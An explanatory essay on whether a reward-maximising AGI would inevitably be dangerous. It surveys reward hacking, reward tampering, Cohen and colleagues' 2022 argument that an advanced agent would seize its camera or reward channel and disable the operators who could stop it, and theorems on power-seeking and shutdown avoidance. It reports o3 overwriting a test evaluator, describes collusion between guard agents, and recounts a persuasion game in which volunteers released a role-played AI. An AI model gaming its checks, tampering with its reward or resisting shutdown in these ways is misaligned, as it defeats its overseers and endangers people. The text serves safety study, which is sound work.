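# Whether a dangerous reward-maximising AGI is inevitable or can be managed

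## What reward maximisation is, and three claims of inevitability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that its designers use to score its performance. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, and developers of language models now use it too. Some researchers argue that the same method, carried far enough, leads to disaster. They argue that a reward-maximising artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, would take control of the process that delivers its reward and displace humanity to keep that control. Others add that somebody is bound to build such a system, or that no design could make one safe. These are three different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't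 support the others.

### Agents, rewards and policies

The pathologist William Thompson posed an early version of the problem in 1933, according to researchers writing in The Conversation. A doctor has two untested treatments and must choose one for each patient in a line, aiming to cure as many people as possible. The doctor learns something from each patient, but those who get the worse treatment are less likely to be cured.

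*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes reward maximisation in general terms by dividing the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the agent receives an observation and responds with an action, which affects what it observes next. The reward is a special observation, a single number that measures progress towards a goal. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, the reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The environment includes even a robot's cameras and motors. It also includes whatever issues the reward, so the source of the reward is part of the world the agent acts on.

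An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on its past experience. Some agents also have a world model, a learned account of how actions lead to observations and rewards. An agent without a world model can learn only which actions have tended to bring reward, while a good world model lets an agent compare plans it has never tried. Here, a reward maximiser is an agent that chooses actions because it expects them to bring the most total reward.

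### How far ahead the agent counts

"Total reward" needs a rule for adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual rule is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵏrₖ

Here rₖ is the reward k steps from now, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent must choose between 5 units of reward now and 10 units three steps from now.

| Stream | Rewards at steps 0, 1, 2, 3 | Return if γ = 0.5 | Return if γ = 0.9 |
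|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 1.25 | 7.29 |

The agent takes the reward of 5 when the discount factor γ is 0.5 and waits for the reward of 10 when γ is 0.9. Its choice changes at a γ of about 0.79, although its knowledge and skill stay the same.

The same arithmetic applies when preparation means giving up reward at first. A reward of 1 at every step without end has a return of 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the agent could instead receive nothing for ten steps and then 2 at every step after that. At γ = 0.9, carrying on as before returns 10 and the alternative about 7. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 100 and about 181. An agent with a discount factor near 1 has a long horizon and will give up reward now for a stronger position later, which is why much of the dispute about takeover depends on the value of γ.

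### The ideal maximiser and the language model

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is reward maximisation with every practical limit removed. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) sets out the formula. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that generates it, so simpler environments count for more. It updates these weights as it gains experience. It then calculates the expected return of each possible action, assuming that it will choose as well as possible at every later step, and takes the action with the highest expected return. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that, with badly chosen starting weights, AIXI can begin almost certain that any departure from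 some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever, and then never discover that this is false. AIXI maximises only the reward number it receives, and its formula has no term for what the designers meant that number to measure.

Developers build language models differently. They first train a network to predict text, then adjust it using scores from a grader, which may be a person or an automated process. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback turns people's preferences between answers into a single number for the training to maximise. For mathematics or programming, a checker can supply the number directly. The model produces answers, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm changes the network to make answers like the high-scoring ones more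 likely.

The training algorithm adjusts a network to increase reward. The resulting model might have the goal of getting reward, helping the user, or some mixture, or it might have no stable goal. AIXI is a reward maximiser by definition, but a language model is one only if training made it one, which has to be determined by experiment. A proof about AIXI therefore does not apply to a commercial chatbot without further argument.

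### Hacking the reward and tampering with it

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as reward. The program learned to circle repeatedly through three targets, which scored more than finishing the race. The scoring worked as written, but it didn't measure what the designers wanted. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, without tampering with the scoring process.

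Reward tampering is interference with the process that produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds. An agent may alter the reward function, meaning the program that computes the reward or the feedback that trains it, or it may corrupt the information that the function receives. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case of the first kind, or something very close to it. METR, a research group that tests how far AI models can work on their own, gave OpenAI's model o3 a programming-contest problem. The model submitted a trivial program and overwrote the evaluator with a version that always returned a perfect score. METR calls any sort of cheating "reward hacking", which is a broader use of the term than the one here. It also points out that models receive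 no reward for their scores on its tests. The incident is therefore evidence of a habit that o3 learned in training, but it doesn't show whether o3 was seeking reward at the time.

The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. OpenAI could have rewarded the boat for finishing the race, but a better-written reward would not stop an agent that can set its own reward to any value. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it is able to do so and the event increases the reward it observes. For an ordinary reward maximiser, tampering meets the second condition whenever it yields more reward than the task, and the agent meets the first once it is capable enough to tamper.

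### Whether reward is enough

Silver and colleagues, all then at DeepMind, offered a reason to build a general intelligence this way. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and some social cunning to protect them. In a rich enough environment, pursuing a single goal requires all these abilities, and the choice of goal hardly matters. They imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying technology or found a pebble-collecting corporation. They therefore conjecture that a powerful agent, learning from reward in a complex world, could become an AGI. They make no guarantee about how fast such an agent would learn, and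 their evidence comes from games and robotic grasping, which are much narrower settings than a complex world.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single number is too limited, because animals balance hunger, thirst, pain and company, and people want several things from a machine at once. Silver and colleagues had already argued that a reward can be a weighted sum of objectives, but maximising a weighted sum rules out some compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on helpfulness and safety. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the lopsided policies gets at least 5 and the balanced one gets 4, so a maximiser never picks the balanced one. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) adds that weighted sums let a gain in user satisfaction offset a breach of safety or privacy that should be ruled out.

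How much a single reward can express has an exact answer. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories and of gambles between them. They prove that a reward and a discount factor can reproduce the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms. The ranking must

- compare every pair;
- contain no cycles;
- stay the same when both options are mixed in equal proportion with a third (independence);
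- allow a break-even gamble between better and worse outcomes (continuity);
- treat delay consistently, so that putting the same step in front of two histories scales the preference between them by a discount factor.

In their version the discount factor may vary from step to step.

A goal with a firm limit violates the independence axiom. Imagine a delivery robot that should carry as many parcels as possible while causing at most one accident a year on average. Plan A delivers 100 parcels a year with one accident, and plan B delivers 150 with two. Plan B exceeds the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides each year whether the robot follows its plan or stays in the depot. Plan A then averages 50 parcels and half an accident a year, and plan B averages 75 parcels and one accident. Both are within the limit, so B is now better. No single reward, maximised on average, produces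 both rankings. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis does not cover such goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) instead uses the same mathematics to argue against the axiom, because living things do have goals of this form, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a limit.

Vamplew and colleagues also object on safety grounds. They think the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every resource. They would rather give an agent several explicit objectives, including safety, and let people inspect and adjust the trade-offs, though they concede that this might not keep a superhuman system manageable. The safety objection seems the stronger of the two. A system can be extremely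 good at pursuing a goal that its designers could not specify properly, and if nearly any reward will produce intelligence, a system's intelligence is not evidence that its reward is harmless.

### The conditional, building and no-remedy claims

The **conditional claim** is that if anyone runs a capable enough reward maximiser, catastrophe follows. The researchers in The Conversation defend a weaker version, that catastrophe is "likely" given a few assumptions about how an advanced agent would treat its own reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on reward tampering. Their agent pursues a fixed proxy for the designer's goal and judges only outcomes. They define catastrophe as doing worse than a threshold set no higher than what an agent ignorant of both the world and the designer's wishes could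 achieve. For example, an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there does less harm than a superintelligent one that rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary objective. Under their conditions, a highly capable agent is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true goal. They note that most known reward hacking is benign, and they prove that limiting capability to the right level both averts the catastrophe and produces something of value.

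The **building claim** is that somebody will build and run such a system whatever others do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. This is evidence that organisations are trying to build AGI, but the building claim also requires that at least one of these systems will be a dangerous reward maximiser, and that law, agreement and prudence will not stop every developer. The researchers in The Conversation, though alarmed, thought there were few enough developers for persuasion to work, and suggested a ban.

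The **no-remedy claim** is that no design or oversight could make such a system lastingly safe. Everitt and colleagues give a partial counterexample with design principles under which an agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward, however capable it becomes. Their result covers only tampering, so the agent could still be maximising the wrong reward.

Each of these claims could be true while the other two are false, provided that the conditional claim is about an ordinary reward maximiser and a remedy is a change to that maximiser or its supervision. The conditional claim alone is true if an unmodified maximiser would be lethal, but a ban on it holds and a version with a short horizon would be safe. The building claim alone is true if companies race to build maximisers, most of them earn their reward most easily by doing honest work, and engineers can correct the few that don't.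 The no-remedy claim alone is true if no method can guarantee permanent safety, but nobody builds a maximiser, and one that was built might never have caused a disaster even without that guarantee.

Calling the catastrophe inevitable means asserting both the conditional claim and the building claim about the same machine. If an argument covers only agents with a long horizon and a rich world model, it isn't strengthened by the fact that companies will keep training language models on grader scores. Inevitability doesn't rest on the no-remedy claim, which bears on whether design can help. If a safe design exists, developers can build it instead, though that protects nobody from a rival who declines to use it. Otherwise, safety depends on everyone leaving the system unbuilt.

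## The 2022 argument that an advanced agent would seize its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue step by step for a version of the conditional claim in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes, and they find that it can never tell a message about the goal from the thing the message refers to. If people send the agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and nothing it observes could prove otherwise.

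### The box and the camera

The paper's main example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always an accurate measure of how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can write a world model for the real world, so the agent starts without one and must learn how its actions change the number.

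In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the hosts asked why the designers couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that a program for choosing actions has no obvious place for such an instruction, although he didn't rule out that somebody might find one. Language models now follow written instructions, but they learned to do so from text and grader scores, and some physical process had to deliver those scores.

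After a while the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The box hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the box displays, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. (Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model.) Both fit the data perfectly, because the camera has only ever seen what the box displayed. But under the box hypothesis, the agent can raise its reward only by making the world better, while under the camera hypothesis, it could do just as well by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

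The agent can find out which hypothesis is right by putting a piece of paper in front of the camera with a different number from the one on the box. Its reward will match the paper, because the computer gives it whatever number the camera reads. That refutes the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent works to control what the camera sees. The same reasoning applies to more ordinary set-ups. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smiling person and might therefore glue a photograph of one over the camera.

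The box's number is always right, so the example sets aside the problem of a badly chosen reward. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", a common name for cases like OpenAI's boat-racing program, because it suggests that writing the reward carefully enough would prevent such failures. In the box example, the reward is exactly what the designers wanted, but the agent still pursues something else because a camera or a wire has to carry the number to it.

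### The six assumptions

Cohen defends the argument's assumptions one at a time in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plainer words than his, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. An advanced agent is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.
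3. It is not likely to have a large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis and in favour of the box hypothesis.
4. A test that separates the two hypotheses costs little according to both of them.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent in a game, if winning is possible.

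Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced agent" to mean one that could take over the world if it wanted to. He doesn't expect human-level AI to threaten humanity's survival, except by helping to create something more advanced.

### Why the agent would suspect the camera

Cohen argues that an agent must form hypotheses about what brings reward to do some valuable tasks. To do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each fifty times, an agent must use its first few attempts at each game to work out what scores, then apply what it has learned. An agent treating a depressed patient would have to guess what is causing the depression and what might help, and it would be unlikely to outperform a human therapist if its guesses were worse. People can think of the camera hypothesis, so an agent that is at least as good at forming hypotheses should think of it too.

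Some agents seem to settle on one explanation and keep it. The podcast's hosts gave the example of a game in which the agent must collect a star that is always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and may simply learn to go right. Cohen answered that such an agent fails once the star moves, so this rigidity limits how capable it can become. His answer is convincing for an agent that keeps receiving reward and can discover its mistake. But he suspected that in some of these experiments the agent no longer sees any reward, so it cannot correct itself. A trained language model is in much the same position when it works for a customer. Whether a trained system would pursue the reward it can theorise about is a separate dispute.

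An agent might also think of the camera hypothesis and dismiss it, as a chess program probably would. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards can explain its rewards with a very simple world model, in which the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward. The rival explanation involves a planet, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records who won. Cohen accepts that such an agent would spend no time on it, but he expects a different result for agents that work in the wider economy. They have to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little to their world model. Developers may also supply them with ready-made world models, much as they now reuse pretrained networks. An agent that dismissed this hypothesis out of hand would probably dismiss many other reasonable ones, which would make it worse at its job.

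The appeal to general competence is the weakest of these reasons, because an agent can be biased against one hypothesis without being dogmatic about everything else. One of the hosts suggested instilling such a bias by blocking the camera with paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a signal for "this doesn't count", such as a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly more complicated camera hypothesis, on which the reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. He allowed that enough measures like this might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never takes it seriously, and said he would like people to investigate.

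AI systems can do useful work in narrow worlds. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, don't need to model the world around them. But Cohen points out that people had to identify those problems as worth solving. He argues that a very advanced agent would be better at this than people are, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to a narrow world. This is a prediction about what developers will find convenient, and narrow systems could remain useful even if it is correct.

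### Why it would run the test

A test takes time and may lose some reward, so whether it is worth running depends on how long the agent would have to enjoy the result. Suppose the box usually displays 0.5. An agent that controlled what the camera saw could receive 1 at every step, a gain of 0.5. Let the agent give the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%, and let the test take one step and cost 0.5 in lost reward. Without discounting, the expected gain from testing is

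p × g × (N − 1)

where p is the probability of the camera hypothesis, g is the gain per step and N is the horizon in steps, one of which goes on the test.

| Probability of camera hypothesis | Horizon in steps | Expected gain | Cost of test | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | about 5,000 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1% | 10 | 0.045 | 0.5 | No |
| 1% | 10 | 0.045 | 0.01 | Yes |
| One in a billion | 1,000,000 | about 0.0005 | 0.5 | No |

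With a probability of 1% and a loss of 0.5 in reward, the test breaks even at a horizon of 101 steps. Discounting has the same effect as a shorter horizon. A discount factor of 0.9 also gives an expected gain of 0.045, and the test is worthwhile only if the factor is above about 0.99. But a short horizon isn't complete protection, because even a ten-step agent would run a test that gave up almost no reward.

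Cohen expects this kind of calculation because an agent can hardly act with extreme competence if it is irrational about what to find out. He adds that the assumption can fail, as it does for an agent he designed, but he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will produce agents that satisfy it.

On the same figures, with a horizon of a million steps and a test that gives up 0.5 in reward, a bias against the camera hypothesis would prevent the test only if it pushed that hypothesis's probability below about one in a million. Under AIXI's rule, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight, so if the camera hypothesis took 20 more bits to write down than the box hypothesis, it would start just below that threshold. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, and doubling the horizon makes up for only one more bit. A small difference in complexity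 can therefore produce an enormous ratio of probabilities. For an agent that works in the real world, nobody knows how big the difference would be, or even which hypothesis would be simpler.

A rational agent won't necessarily experiment. Like AIXI with badly chosen starting weights, an agent that expects exploring to go badly enough can rationally leave the camera alone. Designers can make an agent explore more, but Ebtekar and Cohen point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) that an agent guaranteed to find the best policy must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

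The argument assumes that the agent has at least one way to test between the two hypotheses with little loss of reward. Cohen argues that to deny this, someone would have to show that a very advanced agent could find no such test, and he thinks it unlikely that human operators could block them all. He accepts that the assumption becomes doubtful for an agent with a short horizon, because the test then takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about.

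But the agent also risks getting caught when it runs a test. If people noticed the paper and switched the agent off, it would lose the 0.5 per step that it was already earning. Over a million steps, a 1% chance of discovery means an expected loss of 5,000, which is as much as the agent hoped to gain. A longer horizon doesn't help, because it raises the loss and the gain in proportion. An agent that gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1% therefore needs a test that people are very unlikely to notice or to mind. A sufficiently clever agent might well find one. It may also not need a test. If somebody once left a coffee cup in front of the camera, the agent's records may already show which hypothesis is right.

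Cohen admits in his essay that the original argument left out the assumption that a test is possible. An agent that knows it has stopped seeing its reward can't run one. Cohen treats an impossible test as one that needs infinite resources, so such an agent falls outside the assumption that tests need few. He concludes that the agent would try to satisfy both hypotheses because it couldn't decide between them. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources to protecting it, and also devote vast resources to raising the number on the box. Making the test impossible therefore gives the agent a reason to keep the world in good condition, but doesn't remove its reason to secure the camera. This compromise would look less reassuring with a real measure of human welfare in place of a perfect box.

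### From tampering to catastrophe

Taping a 1 over its own camera would not make an agent harmful, and one of the podcast's hosts suggested that it might seal its room, collect the maximum reward and stop there. Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. He said that if the agent could raise its chance of uninterrupted reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it would do so. If an interruption would deprive it of a million steps at a reward of 1, that improvement adds 0.9 units of expected reward. This is a tiny fraction of the total, but the agent incurs no penalty for the energy it uses, so nothing offsets the gain.

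The summary in The Conversation lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that might damage the camera. More energy can always make such damage a little less likely, so the agent would compete with people for every usable joule on Earth. People need some of that energy to grow food and would starve if the agent won, even though it would not be hostile to them.

The host was not persuaded, and asked why the agent wouldn't simply change its own memory to record the maximum reward, which would be easier. Cohen answered that its operators would notice and shut it down, so an agent with a long horizon would alter its memory only if it could also stop them. He doubts that the argument applies to advanced agents that are unable to take over, because they would lose reward by doing anything that looked bad. OpenAI's o3 overwrote its evaluator in a way that METR could easily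 see, which would be unexpected from the kind of agent Cohen describes.

He also conceded that once the agent is almost certain of maximum reward forever, doing something unprecedented becomes less attractive, because it might go wrong. This weakens the picture of endless expansion. He was talking about the agent taking its own computer apart, but the point applies equally to an untried system for deflecting comets. More resources make the reward safer only if acquiring them creates less risk than it removes. This may limit what the agent does about comets, but it gives people little protection, because at the start the people who can switch the agent off are a much greater threat to its reward than any comet, and the agent would remove that threat first.

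The numbered assumptions don't fully cover this part of the argument. An agent that tampers with its reward and could defeat humanity threatens everyone's survival only if further resources keep making it more secure and it leaves people too little to live on. Cohen gives reasons for both, but someone could accept all six assumptions and still think the agent would stop expanding before it took the resources people need to grow food.

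### Whether the agent could win

The assumption about rich action spaces puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a takeover is impossible. A program that can only move chess pieces has few ways to affect the outside world, but an agent that can write to people has many more, because people can act for it. Cohen cites a role-playing experiment from 2002 in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade three people to give it greater access to the world. All three had been sure that nothing could sway them, but two gave in. A game with three volunteers is slight evidence about operators with real responsibilities, but it shows that people's confidence beforehand is a poor guide to whether they will resist.

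One of the hosts observed that large, well-organised groups have tried to take over the world and failed, which is some evidence against the assumption. Cohen agreed that it is very hard. He assumes only that it is possible for something much more capable than those groups, and he accepts that physical confinement might make it impossible in particular cases. But the lack of a proof that something is impossible is weak evidence that anyone can do it, so this assumption is less well supported than the ones about hypotheses and experiments.

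The assumption that the agent would beat weaker opponents is close to true by definition. "Sufficiently advanced" means capable of taking over the world, so an agent that could not outwit humanity would not qualify. Cohen says the assumption amounts to the claim that dangerous AI is a coherent idea. Anyone who doubts that such an agent will ever exist is disputing a forecast about technology, which is not part of the argument.

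A more practical objection is that people would use their own advanced agents as guards. Cohen replies that if the guards are also long-term reward maximisers, they would seize their own rewards if they could. The strongest agent could offer to run a program that takes over the world and guarantees them all maximum reward, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. Two equally strong agents could make a similar bargain, since one system for deflecting comets would protect them both.

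He considers the case where designers give one agent the goal of thwarting another, and compares it to two people shooting basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides, hoping the balls will collide every time. Sooner or later one of them will slip, and the other will score. The comparison is persuasive for a balance that has to last forever. The bargain between guard and agent is less secure than he suggests, because the guard would have to trust a more powerful agent to keep its word after the takeover. His reply also assumes that the guards share the flaw of the agent they watch, so it does not apply to guards without long-term goals.

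### Whether reinforcement learning could get that far

The argument holds only if reinforcement learning, or something like it, can produce an agent this capable. Richard Loosemore's *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, an essay from about 2016, argues that it can't. Loosemore, a cognitive psychologist, accepts that reinforcement works in small circuits with clear rewards, but objects to the idea that it could control a whole intelligent system.

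His first piece of evidence is the history of psychology. Behaviourists tried to explain behaviour through connections that rewards strengthen, as when a rat presses a lever by chance, receives a food pellet and presses again. The theory failed for most human behaviour, partly because the rewards come so late. A student may live in poverty for years at college to get a good job, without ever having been through college and rewarded for it before. Behaviourists kept adding mechanisms to the theory to deal with such cases, until reinforcement played no part in the explanation.

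Loosemore thought AI had done no better. Entrants in a 2008 reinforcement learning competition controlled a simulated helicopter and drove an underpowered car up a hill, and he saw little change since. He claimed the computing power reinforcement learning needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task, so that learning to cook a meal would take all the computing power in the local galactic cluster.

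Readers who replied to Loosemore said he had mistaken reinforcement learning for a mechanism. In modern usage, it is the problem of choosing actions to get reward, and any method that solves it counts. A program can predict the reward from each action by whatever method works best, then take the most promising action. If the computation needed for prediction grows exponentially, that is a fault of the particular prediction method. One reader proposed that reinforcement learning could be very strong when combined with powerful unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in data without labels or rewards.

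Developers have since built something close to that combination in language models, which can write programs and solve difficult mathematical problems, so Loosemore's forecast was wrong. His remark about the extra machinery has held up better. He asked why a single number should decide everything a system does if other parts of it do most of the thinking. A system that treated rewards more flexibly could have internal checks that stopped it from tampering with its sensors. Language models can choose each word without explicitly calculating expected reward, so their success doesn't show that they plan for reward.

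Another reader told Loosemore that the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on how the system works, because a program of almost any design might game whatever mechanism represents its preferences, for example by writing a larger number into its own memory. This claim is broader than the 2022 paper's. Cohen and colleagues' argument relies on the agent learning its goal from observations that it can interfere with, so it doesn't cover systems that get their goals another way.

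### Which claim the argument supports

On Hear This Idea, Cohen described the argument as pushing uncertainty about the future into its assumptions. Four of the six assumptions contain "likely" or "probably". If each had an independent 90% chance of holding for a given agent, the chance that all six held would be 53%. They are probably not independent, and the figure would be higher if whatever makes one hold tends to make the others hold too.

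The argument supports the conditional claim only for an agent that plans over a long horizon with a learned world model, acts in the real world, keeps receiving reward through a channel it can reach, and can defeat everyone who would stop it. Such an agent would probably seize its reward through ordinary competence, and catastrophe follows if securing that reward always takes more resources. The argument doesn't extend to chess programs, agents that maximise only the next few rewards, or human-level AI.

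The 2022 argument does not support the claim that a dangerous reward-maximising AGI will inevitably be built, and Cohen's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rests on separate judgements about laws and developers. The finding that an agent can "never" separate the message from its meaning is about an idealised agent with no special protection, so it does not establish that the danger has no remedy. The same paper discusses five approaches to avoiding the problem and raises concerns about each. The summary in The Conversation includes a call for technical researchers to design advanced agents that violate the argument's assumptions.

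## Theorems on power-seeking and when a takeover pays

Unlike the 2022 argument, an older argument for catastrophe doesn't require an agent to take control of its own reward. Staying in operation, gaining resources and learning more help an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with very different goals should all pursue these things. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it the instrumental convergence thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, groups most of the proposed means under the heading of power, because survival, resources and information all make an agent better able to bring about what it wants.

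If the thesis is true of reward maximisers, designers can't make one safe just by giving it a harmless goal. An AI that collects pebbles would have as much reason to resist being switched off as one that maximises paperclips. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for the thesis informally. Since 2015 several researchers have tried to prove it, but their results are narrower than the thesis.

### A universe divided into regions

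*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into separate regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, using resources from a common pool. Some actions consume resources, some produce them, and some are available only if the agent already holds certain resources. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the strategy with the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

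The proofs turn on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a course of action in one region that gives back the resources it uses and at some point yields more. Their example is making solar panels, which eventually repay the energy that went into them. Suppose an agent has a cheap lunch available that doesn't get in the way of its plans elsewhere. They prove that:

- if the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its best strategies extracts resources there;
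- if those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best strategies extract resources there;
- if the agent does care about the region, the same holds as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

Suppose the state of the region where people live can change the agent's total reward by at most 10 points. If resources from that region would add 11 points elsewhere, the agent takes some. The theorems don't establish how much it takes, and they would hold even if it only put a few solar panels in a desert.

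Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a more drastic result from a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a string of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. It can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. If the human region counts for nothing and there are enough 0s elsewhere to fix, the agent burns every bit in it, or all but one. If the human region counts, every bit in it ends up as a 1 or burned, except for at most one 0. Either way, the agent doesn't leave the region as people might have wanted it.

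Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the suggestion that a powerful agent would ignore people because space offers so much more. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold about 100 million more on average. An agent able to harvest this energy would do so in addition to mining the asteroids, unless harvesting used more resources than it yielded. It would also trade with people only while it gained more from trading than from taking. These answers are sound for the agent in the model, but the model assumes that the agent is powerful enough to take what it likes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and that no real system can maximise exactly. Their agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model cannot easily represent the agent's own destruction.

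### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) address survival more directly. They consider every reward function an agent might have and ask which actions are best under most of them.

In a simple example, an agent can move left or right. Moving left takes it to a single end state, "off", where it stays forever. Moving right takes it to a junction, from which it can reach any of three other end states. If the reward for each end state is drawn at random from the same distribution, and the agent is patient enough for only the end state to matter, then each of the four is equally likely to carry the highest reward. Moving right is best three times in four because three of the four end states lie that way, even though the agent has no particular wish to stay on.

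Turner and colleagues' theorems don't require the rewards to be random. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, to the four end states. The 10 falls on "off" in 6 of them and on one of the states to the right in the other 18. The theorems use "most" in this sense. If the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, then for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger side as favour the smaller.

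They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest return the agent could get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and the average is over possible reward functions. The factor in front converts a return into a reward per step. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only collect that state's reward. A state that offers a choice between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

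Under the conditions Turner and colleagues set, moves that keep more options open tend to lead to more power and to be optimal. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as one state with no exit, so an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time tends to avoid it. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man without its usual scoring. If a ghost waits on the left, going left ends the game, while the other directions keep thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the real score.

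Under the formal definition of power, a move towards less power can be more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the move towards less power is optimal two-thirds of the time. This can happen because power measures how well an agent could do on average, while a move's chance of being optimal depends on how often it beats the alternatives, not by how much.

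### What the counting assumes

These results are about an agent that acts optimally in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe, and that receives a reward for each state it visits. How much the agent values future rewards also matters. With a discount factor of 0, the agent in the example above compares only the rewards for "off" and the junction. If both rewards come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be higher, so going right is best only half the time. The general result about avoiding shutdown is for agents that count all future steps equally. Turner and colleagues also have theorems for every discount factor, but these require symmetries in the environment that they describe as hard to satisfy.

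The count gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also conjecture, but don't prove, the claim that matters most for catastrophe, which is that an agent with a discount factor near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

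Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They require only that it be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing some setting can redirect it from one outcome to another. If each of the four end states can be reached under some setting, and no state is privileged, more settings will send the agent right than left, even if it chooses imperfectly. They suggest that the reward function used in training might be such a setting for advanced systems, but they label this speculation. For it to be true, a model's goals would have to follow changes in its training reward closely enough, which experiments would need to test.

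### From useful to catastrophic

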